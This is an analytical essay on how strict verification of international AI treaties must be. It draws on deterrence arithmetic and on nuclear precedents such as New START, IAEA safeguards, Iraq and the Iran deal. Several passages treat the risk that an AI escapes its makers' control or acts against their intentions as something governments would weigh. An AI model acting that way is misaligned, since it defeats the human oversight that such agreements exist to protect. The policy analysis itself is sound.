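In the earlier New START example, the cheat would have gained very little from hiding 100 warheads, so a modest chance of discovery and a mild penalty could have been enough. But if a hidden AI project might win lasting power over every rival, the gain G could be far larger than any sanction, and the chance of detection d would have to be close to 100 per cent to deter cheating.

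A harsher penalty can partly substitute for better detection. Suppose the gain from cheating is 100 times the penalty, but monitors can manage only a 90 per cent chance of detection. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to rise to a ninth of the gain, about 11 times its original size.

This calculation depends on the cheat's own estimate of d. Sensors that a government doesn't know about will not deter it if it thinks it has found a perfect hiding place. Monitors therefore have some reason to reveal what they can see, even though this also helps a cheat avoid them.

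### Many chances to miss

Even a high detection rate leaves a large total risk if enough projects try to evade detection. Suppose five projects each have an independent 90 per cent chance of discovery. The chance that monitors find all five is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that they miss at least one. To reduce that to 1 per cent, monitors would need a 99.8 per cent chance of finding each project.

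If a single government made all five attempts, monitors would probably catch the first, and other countries would then watch that government much more closely. Separate projects might all use the same hiding method, in which case monitors would tend to find all of them or none. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance of missing any would be only 10 per cent, but monitors that missed one would miss all five.

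The calculation therefore matters most to people who fear the AI itself, because they have to count every country and company that might try. A long agreement also allows more attempts. With one independent attempt a year for 20 years, the chance of missing at least one is 88 per cent if the detection rate is 90 per cent, and 18 per cent even at 99 per cent. A project that escapes detection may still fail to build anything dangerous, so the chance of disaster is lower than these figures.

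One attempt could also lead to others. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI describes a state that rushes to build superintelligence because it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it. Members that doubted they could stop it might abandon the agreement and join the race, even though monitors had detected the attempt.

### If the gain is large but improbable

A government considering a hidden run would not know whether it would work. If success would be worth 100 times the penalty but has only a 1 per cent chance, the expected gain equals the penalty, and the break-even probability of detection falls from 99 to 50 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the break-even probability is 91 per cent. For a prize this large, ordinary verification tolerances are enough to deter only if success is very unlikely.

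Leaders can also misjudge the odds, as Soviet leaders seem to have done when they invested heavily in secret biological weapons. A strict standard gives some protection against leaders who cheat because they are too optimistic.

Scher and colleagues focus on the potential victims and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. That is a strong reason to want good monitoring, but it does little to justify rejecting an agreement because its monitoring is imperfect, since without the agreement governments and companies could openly build the same dangerous AI. A treaty that catches nine in ten such projects may leave a frightening risk and still be much safer than no treaty.

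### If the cheat also fears its own AI

In the deterrence formula, an undetected success is pure gain. But suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its AI would escape control, and considers that outcome nine times as bad as victory (G) would be good. Its expected gain from cheating is then 0.9 × G − 0.1 × 9G, which is zero, so it has no reason to cheat even with no chance of being detected.

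Katzke and Futerman build their case for cooperation on this kind of fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. They argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other is doing so. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, but their description of the game requires this order.)

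Let p be a government's confidence that its rival is holding back. Its expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) if it races, so holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why they claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still allow cooperation.

But the 11 per cent depends on numbers Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the government would need 50 per cent confidence. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough. If racing alone were still worth 2 but being left behind were worth −100, because the rival's victory would be permanent, the government would need 93 per cent confidence. Someone who fears defeat much more than an even race can therefore accept the model and still want very good verification.

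In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would build. Holding back would be the better choice only if something lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build to below 10 per cent.

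Monitoring could do that even if it were far from perfect. Suppose it has a 56 per cent chance of finding a Chinese project if one exists, never raises a false alarm, and finds nothing. The probability that China has a hidden project then falls from 20 per cent to 0.2 × 0.44 / (0.2 × 0.44 + 0.8), which is just under 10 per cent. Monitoring has to be better when the two governments trust each other less at the outset. If American suspicion started at 50 per cent, monitoring would need an 89 per cent chance of finding the project to get the same result.

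Fear deters cheating only if the leaders share it. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are rational and well informed. A government that considers the AI easy to control would expect the benefits without the danger, and would be the most likely to cheat.

### If the penalty includes war

Losing a major war could harm a government as much as a decisive advantage would benefit it. If war were certain to follow detection, S would equal G, and a 50 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. But attacking a nuclear power could also be disastrous for the attacker, so a nuclear-armed cheat may doubt that war would follow. If it sees only a one-in-ten chance of war, and ordinary sanctions would do harm equal to a hundredth of the gain, the break-even probability of detection rises back to about 90 per cent.

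The threat might still be more believable than it sounds. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country facing permanent subjugation could choose to launch a limited attack on its rival's data centres, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and hope that the war stayed small. They think the prospect of such a war may be enough to enforce an agreement.

Threatening war would lower the detection probability needed, but governments would need more confidence in each finding. In the earlier example of 500 data centres, a government that bombed every flagged site would hit about 11 compliant sites for each violating one.

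## The case for ordinary arms-control tolerances

Suppose a government secretly trains a model that is a year ahead of anyone else's. To gain power over a rival, it must still turn the model into working weapons, factories or intelligence tools. People who favour ordinary tolerances think this would take years, and that the rival would be learning in the meantime. If they are right, a hidden training run would help the cheat only a little, like the 100 extra warheads in the New START example.

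### From a trained model to national power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will change the world slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces a new AI method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. They accept that inventions can come suddenly, but think each later stage has its own speed limit.

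Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar lag in AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

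Progress is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to make them safe enough for each new set of roads before they could learn from driving there. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Developers in a covert programme would find such mistakes harder to catch, because they could not release their model to millions of users and study the failures.

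Narayanan and Kapoor expect any AI arms races to stay within particular industries, where ordinary regulators can deal with them. They see no obvious reason for countries to race to deploy unsafe AI, because most of the accidents would happen at home. They compare this with nuclear power, which never set off a race like the one over nuclear weapons. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and a treaty partner would fear military uses most.

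### Whether armies would be faster

Armies seem to have similar trouble putting AI to use. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) argues that, nuclear weapons aside, military power will depend on drone factories, AI and its data centres, battlefield data and, perhaps most importantly, the political and organisational ability to deploy them all. Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, and its manufacturers revise their designs within weeks because they hear directly from units at the front. The United States leads the world in AI, but a better AI model would not have closed its gap with Ukraine in drone production. In December 2025 the Pentagon was aiming to make 300,000 drones by 2027, which Ukraine would use in a month or less.

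Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, has a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to integrate artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. He suggests that China might even be content to let American companies reach AGI first, if it expected to copy their work and use it better.

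Cyberattacks are the main exception. A specialist in military AI interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, which does not depend on physical logistics. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They propose strengthening likely targets, such as hospitals and power grids. A government that had not done so would have more reason to fear a hidden model.

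AI might also speed up its own adoption. In May 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and several colleagues acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, mounting evidence that AI agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. If such agents could rewrite an army's software or redesign its production lines, adoption might take far less time than it did with electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but only at first.

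### How rivals catch up

Narayanan and Kapoor write that hostile states can match the best AI models within months. The main techniques are widely known, and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They therefore consider keeping powerful AI in a few hands a brittle strategy, since one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. If export controls can protect a lead for only a few months, secrecy may not protect one for much longer.

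But their estimate comes from a world where companies sell access to their best models and others publish theirs. A rival can study those models, but not one that a covert programme kept secret. Cheaper training would also make cheating harder to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training costs fall.

Rivals could catch up quickly even if AI advanced much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts in the RAND and Perry World House collection that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He also thinks AI companies are far from able to stop determined states from stealing their work. Other states would therefore be close behind, lacking mainly the computing power to adapt and run what they stole.

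Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI's effects would probably build up gradually. He pointed out that a slightly worse version of most inventions is easier to build. If many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, someone will build it first. Before any AI could transform the world in a year, other AI systems should therefore have begun to transform it over several years, and the leader's rivals would already be using them.

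One objection is that people and chimpanzees have fairly similar brains, yet only people build rockets, so perhaps a small improvement in AI could also have an enormous effect. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers are looking for useful abilities and would probably find the smaller improvements along the way.

Christiano's "slow takeoff" would still be very fast. He defined it as economic output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, roughly the recent rate, the world economy takes about 23 years to double.

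A lead of a given length would matter more as growth sped up. If two economies follow the same path six months apart, the leader is 1.5 per cent larger when growth is 3 per cent a year, 9 per cent larger when output doubles every four years, and 41 per cent larger when it doubles every year. Economic output is only a rough guide to military power, but a delay in detection that is harmless at the start of a gradual takeoff could be dangerous near the end.

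### Why a large lead might still not win

James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, doubts that even a large lead in AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. He argues in the RAND and Perry World House collection that reaching AGI first would not bring a sudden leap in military advantage, because the other side could still destroy some of the leading country's cities. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Faster economic growth would not let the United States overcome that deterrent.

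To escape retaliation, the leader would need either a nearly perfect missile defence or a first strike that destroyed almost every enemy weapon. Fearon expects a first strike to depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. For example, if 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be only 37 per cent. If AI raised the reliability of each step to 99.99 per cent, that chance would rise to 90 per cent, but the attacker could not check the estimate beforehand. The defender could meanwhile add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find ways to deliver bombs without missiles.

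Fearon is less confident about conflicts over territory that is not vital to a nuclear power. He says an AI that could disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own side's could greatly help a conventional attack in the short run, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. He gives Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help an attacker. A hidden model, like Russia's illegal cruise missile, might endanger a smaller country without changing the balance between the superpowers.

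In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI development has a critical point after which people can no longer stay in control. They say nobody can know on the day of a system's release whether it will transform anything, because that depends on how people use it.

Leaders might still act as though the first to build AGI will win. Mueller thinks their beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than the technology itself, since a government that expected permanent defeat might attack first. So a verification standard that experts considered adequate might not reassure frightened leaders.

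### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but sole possession of the most powerful weapon was not enough to control its rival. During those four years, Moscow tightened its hold on eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

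Historians give several reasons, beginning with the small number of bombs. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), David Alan Rosenberg reports that the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The military kept them unassembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry them.

In May 1949, an American military committee led by Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into western Europe. The Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed about 27 million of its people. The attack would have killed about 1.5 per cent of the population,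 far below McNamara's later standard of a fifth to a quarter.

Stalin also took care not to look intimidated. The historian David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because concessions might look like weakness. The bomb therefore gave the United States some influence over Soviet behaviour, but far less than control.

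Critics can reply that the American nuclear monopoly is a weak test of what a decisive weapon would do. The stockpile was small, and the United States chose not to use it against the Soviet Union. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) documents that some American officials and officers took preventive war seriously in the years after the monopoly ended, but the government rejected it. A more ruthless government might have chosen differently, and so might the kind of AI that Bostrom feared.

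The American nuclear monopoly might also have become decisive if it had lasted longer. In 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953. By then, the United States had roughly a thousand bombs. AI developers might not face the delay that kept the early stockpile small. Each bomb needed its own plutonium or uranium, but a developer can copy a finished model immediately and needs only enough chips to run the copies.

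The history is good reason to doubt that being first is enough to win, but it is much weaker evidence that a lead would stay harmless if it lasted and its owner kept building on it.

### The standard this would support

On this argument, a verification standard aimed at large and sustained violations is sufficient, which does not require believing that cheating is harmless. Under Daley's agreement, monitors might need a very high chance of discovering a programme of repeated undeclared runs before the cheat could use the results widely. They could accept a real chance of missing a single run slightly above the threshold. Daley describes the aim as making "consequential cheating detectable early enough to answer".

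Catching a long programme is much easier than catching every run, because monitors get more chances. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a project in any month. They would catch a four-month run before it ended 34 per cent of the time and a two-year programme 92 per cent of the time. Under the earlier deterrence formula, a smaller gain from cheating also lowers the detection probability needed to deter it.

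Few of the writers who support these premises conclude that AI treaties could accept ordinary arms-control tolerances. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation policies for AI, which they think would be infeasible to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. Ferguson considers AI treaties unwise because software and data are easy to hide or falsify. The editors of the RAND and Perry World House collection say its contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. Slow adoption makes a missed violation less dangerous, but it doesn't make monitoring easier or an agreement more attractive.

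### The country that stands still

The argument so far assumes that the victim is developing AI too. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years because it had started a crash programme in August 1945, with the help of stolen designs. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have required it to give up its own bomb project while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working.

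A country that obeys a cap on AI is in the position Moscow refused to accept. It has stopped, so it can't rely on its own progress to keep up with a country that cheats. Christiano's argument is also weaker in this case, because it depends on many people building slightly worse versions, and a ban would stop most of those people.

Suppose two countries start at the same level and one begins a hidden project that advances at half the present pace of open development. The table shows the project's lead in months of progress at that open pace.

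| What the compliant country does | Cheat's lead after one year | Cheat's lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Stops development | 6 months | 12 months |
| Continues at 30 per cent of the present pace | about 2.5 months | about 5 months |
| Continues at the present pace | none | none |

If the project had a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each month, it would last ten months on average, long enough to gain a five-month lead over a country that had stopped. But it would have an 8 per cent chance of lasting at least two years and gaining a lead of a year or more. If AI began to speed up its own development, the lead could grow much faster than the table shows.

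Supporters of ordinary tolerances can answer that governments should choose agreements that let every party keep developing AI. Daley's agreement does this, as in the last row of the table. A hidden project could still add to the cheating side's open research and surprise the other side, but the other side would not have stopped its own development. The objection is much stronger against MIRI's draft, which would halt progress for everyone.

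A country that complied with a halt could still keep chips in monitored storage and researchers ready to resume work. If another country cheated, these reserves would let the compliant country recover quickly, as would the weapons in Wiesner's supervised depots under an arms agreement. It would also keep its nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, those weapons would protect it from conquest while it caught up, even if it had done no AI research for years.

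In a world that had stopped building advanced AI, a country that cheated would have few robots or large computing clusters for its new model to use, and other countries might notice if it started building them. An agreement that left large clusters and automated factories in place would make it easier for the country to put its model to use.

These answers address the fear of a rival much better than the fear of the AI itself. Catching up is no defence against a system that has escaped human control, and rapid diffusion would give more people the chance to build one. Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero and that further research might settle the question. A government that considers the risk substantial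 would still need to catch small projects, even if the rest of the world adopted AI slowly.

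## The case for nonproliferation as the nuclear comparison

A country's first nuclear weapon changes its strategic position far more than its thousandth. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, has faced no such attack, though its artillery within range of Seoul already gave it some protection.

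Nonproliferation agreements, mainly the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), aim to stop countries from getting a first nuclear weapon. Treaties like New START never had to do this, because both parties already had thousands. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has joined the NPT, promising not to acquire any and accepting inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

People who prefer this comparison argue that a first dangerous AI model would resemble a first bomb, because a single success would change its owner's position. If so, negotiators could borrow a strict standard that the IAEA has had for half a century. Its inspectors try to detect the loss of enough material for one weapon, whereas New START left about two thousand American warheads in storage uncounted. But the inspectors don't claim they would be certain to detect a loss, so their standard is less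 demanding than the near-certainty some people want for AI.

### How safeguards work

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to 3 to 5 per cent for most power stations, or to about 90 per cent for a bomb. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel. Making these materials is the hardest step in building a bomb, so the IAEA focuses on tracking them.

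*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) describes how it does this. (Mauricio Baker did the study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.) First, under the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the NPT requires, a government declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. The operators then keep accounts of how much material each area holds and how much enters and leaves.

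Even a false declaration can help inspectors, because a government that lies has to keep many details consistent. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration.

Inspectors then check the accounts at the declared sites by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Because a cheat might empty a few containers or take a little from many, inspectors check many containers quickly and measure a random sample precisely. If someone has taken a little material from 50 of a plant's 500 containers, a random sample of 22 has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50. If someone has emptied a single container, the same sample has only about a 4 per cent chance of including it, but a quick check of every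 container would probably find it.

For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion from a declared site. It sets the amount it aims to detect, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and a deadline for detecting it, which ranges from one month to a year depending on the material. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched a store. If nobody has, the last count still holds, which inspectors call "continuity of knowledge".

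None of this reveals much about a plant that a government has never declared. Many countries have therefore accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires them to report related activities such as making centrifuges. It also lets inspectors visit almost any location, generally with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium. A government that says it cannot give access to an undeclared place must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in some other way.

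Inspectors still need to know where to look. Baker identifies four countries where the IAEA investigated secret nuclear facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it did so mainly because of tips from national intelligence agencies, and in Syria's case the tip came after Israel had bombed the reactor. The fourth was Iraq, where an IAEA account shows that inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War also relied on leads from governments. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on American and Chinese spies in the same way, and would have to judge whether their tips were genuine.

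### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities while a secret weapons programme operated in buildings next door. They uncovered the programme only after an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. According to Hirsch (2004), prewar estimates suggested that Iraq would need at least four or five years to make enough material for a bomb. The programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected, so intelligence agencies had missed a great deal too.

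Iraq also planned to break the rules at a declared site. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, and aimed to turn it into metal by April 1991. Coalition air raids stopped the work that January. The IAEA later described the plan as a readily detectable violation, but a government that expected to have a bomb within months might not have cared about detection, and other countries would have had very little time to respond.

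The negotiators who designed comprehensive safeguards in the early 1970s did not intend them to find secret plants. Baker reports several explanations. The negotiators thought most countries would find it too difficult to produce bomb material without outside help, and they expected intelligence agencies to discover and report any secret plants. They also believed that governments would refuse to let inspectors go wherever they liked, which was probably true at the time.

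Iraq made governments willing to accept stricter checks. The IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples and demanding the designs of new plants earlier. It also started a reform called Programme 93+2, which PNNL, an American national laboratory, traces to events in both Iraq and North Korea. The programme led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997.

Each country has to accept its own protocol, and many still have not. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had a protocol, according to the IAEA. According to a 2026 statement from the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use in 75 states, and is still evaluating whether it can conclude the same for another 63 with both agreements. Inspectors therefore can't yet rule out secret nuclear activities in nearly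 half of the countries where they have their strongest powers.

### A clean record with few tests

Baker found that the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. For nonproliferation, that system is a comprehensive safeguards agreement with an Additional Protocol. Under the older comprehensive agreements alone, inspectors missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, though none of these countries had built a bomb before its programme was discovered or abandoned.

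No country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the NPT. This partly answers Scher and colleagues, who consider the treaty too weak a model for AI because four countries acquired nuclear weapons despite it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they never accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspectors had discovered in 1992, 14 years before its first nuclear test, that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In these cases the treaty's membership and enforcement failed, but its inspectors did fairly well.

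But the strongest system has rarely been tested. Baker knows of no country that tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while it had an Additional Protocol in force. He counts one country, Iran, as having pursued a weapons programme under a protocol, though Iran denies seeking a bomb. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites there, but Iran's limited cooperation kept them from learning the details.

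One success is weak evidence of the detection rate. Inspectors who catch only half of all attempts to cheat would have a 50 per cent chance of a perfect record after one attempt. Inspectors would have to catch about 29 independent attempts without a miss before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 90 per cent of attempts, because 0.9^29 is just under 5 per cent.

The record also leaves out any programme that nobody found. If inspectors caught two programmes and missed two others that are still secret, their record would look perfect. Baker acknowledges this but doubts there are many such cases. A government that builds a bomb usually wants others to know, since a secret weapon neither deters enemies nor brings prestige, and new leaders sometimes reveal their predecessors' programmes. These reasons are less reassuring for AI, because a government could use a hidden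 model for research or spying without telling anyone.

The small number of attempts to build a bomb could be a sign that inspections worked, if fear of discovery kept governments from trying. But many governments had other reasons not to try, such as American protection, and the record cannot show how much the inspectors contributed.

### A year's warning from Iran

The Obama administration judged the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran by how long Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the deal. It wanted that time to be at least a year, up from two or three months before the deal. Negotiators achieved this mainly by limiting Iran's equipment and material. For example, Iran could keep only about 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at an enrichment level of no more than 3.67 per cent.

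A long breakout time also makes inspectors' work less urgent. Under the deal, Iran could dispute access to a suspicious undeclared site for up to 24 days, which would use up about 7 per cent of a year's warning. With a breakout time of two weeks, Iran could have the material for a bomb before the inspectors got in.

The one-year target assumed that Iran would use its known plants. The deal also extended monitoring to uranium mines, mills and centrifuge production, and required Iran to get approval for a wide range of nuclear imports, so that a secret plant would have needed its own secret supplies.

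The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) records that Iran accepted restrictions and gave the IAEA more information under the deal, after ignoring most of the Security Council's demands. But President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. By July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

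Inspectors could still see the declared material. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, they visited Iranian facilities almost every day until June 2025 and put the stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms. Most or all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, and the stock would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

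On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board adopted a resolution on Iran's breaches. The United States and three European governments welcomed the resolution in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attack. Both countries went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the first attack. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran says it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. MIRI's "verification at gunpoint" depends on a similar threat, and in Iran carrying out the threat ended most of the verification. Miles Brundage had argued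 in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that such an institution would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

An AI agreement could still borrow the idea of a minimum breakout time. At the speed assumed earlier for Daley's agreement, 8,000 H100s would take a year to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If each country could keep no more than that many chips outside monitoring, its breakout time for such a run would be about a year.

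But training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, then a year later the same 8,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in four months. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes very little. PRCP (2024), a peace research centre in Prague, warns that an equivalent quantity for compute would keep changing.

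### Chips, data centres and models

Safeguards for AI would cover chips instead of uranium and plutonium. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), bombs and advanced models both need scarce physical inputs, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. The supply chain for the best chips is also more concentrated than the one for uranium, which should make secret production easier to prevent.

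In Baker's sketch of how inspectors might track chips, each chip would carry a unique identifier, owners would declare its location, and inspectors would ask to see a random selection. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 IAEA tools and rates a similar inventory of data-centre hardware as hardly feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand one. Krawec gives the highest rating to a shared database of public information about AI projects, because it needs no government's consent.

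Even with perfect records of every chip, inspectors would miss some violations. Nuclear accounting works because diverted material goes missing from a declared site, but an operator who uses 24,000 chips for a forbidden training run still has all of them afterwards. Inspectors could confirm that nobody had moved the chips to a secret site and still not know what the chips had computed.

An enrichment plant's centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, just as a data centre can run permitted or forbidden training. But a sample from the plant shows how far the operator has enriched the uranium. Training leaves no such physical trace, so inspectors would need to check the chips' records, the software or the models. Baker finds no obvious precedent for this in nuclear arms control.

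The trained model would correspond to the bomb. Controls on nuclear material still limit a country that has built one bomb, but once a country has a trained model, it can freely copy the weights, the file of numbers that training produces.

Deleting a model would also be harder to prove than dismantling a bomb. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors could then compare its remaining uranium with its production records. A government that claimed to have deleted a model could not show that no copies were left. In that respect, preventing the first dangerous model matters even more than preventing the first bomb.

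The first dangerous AI model would also be harder to identify than a first bomb. Physics determines roughly how much material a bomb needs, and a nuclear test leaves little doubt that a country has one. If AI develops gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there may be no single model that changes its owner's position the way a first bomb does, which would weaken the case for borrowing the nonproliferation standard.

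### Who would be inspected

The NPT mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in preventing those countries from acquiring them, and both kept their own arsenals. An AI agreement would have to restrain the United States and China first, because they lead in AI.

Enforcement would be harder for an AI agreement than for nuclear nonproliferation. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to comply with its obligations. An AI inspectorate could refer the United States or China to the council, but either could veto any action against itself.

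The leading AI countries would also be the hardest to inspect. A paper published by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade suggests that inspectors might need more than the Additional Protocol's powers in countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants. By the same reasoning, the United States and China would need the most intrusive inspections because they have far more large data centres than any other country, but they also have the most secrets to protect.

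Countries have not agreed on which of them may have advanced AI and which may not. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a device before 1967. The other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. PRCP argues that controls on AI hardware would need a comparable "grand bargain". India refused to join the NPT because it considered the division discriminatory, and a country asked to give up advanced AI would lose large civilian benefits as well as a weapon.

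Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, expect that an attempt to stop AI from spreading would fail because the technology is general-purpose and widely available. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also expresses doubt that governments could control the spread of models. These objections are strongest against a ban on AI in general. A rule covering only the largest training runs would affect far fewer countries, at least until better methods made such runs cheap.

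According to the Bulletin, the comparison is seriously flawed because there is no clear line between civilian and military AI. A country without nuclear weapons has very little civilian reason to enrich uranium to 90 per cent, so finding uranium enriched to that level is strong evidence of a bomb programme. A company may want a very large model simply to sell it, so finding one would be much weaker evidence of a military programme.

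Baker replies that nuclear power raises a similar problem, which inspectors have managed without closing power stations. He thinks the main obstacles to verifying large training runs could be reduced to ones that nuclear inspectors have already overcome. But this would first require affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and an early inspection system that governments could strengthen later. These methods are still in development.

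The nonproliferation comparison fits other countries better than it fits the United States and China, the two leaders in AI. If those two agreed on limits for themselves, they could offer other governments access to chips if those governments accepted safeguards on their data centres. The agreement the United States and China would still need with each other would look more like an arms treaty between rivals.

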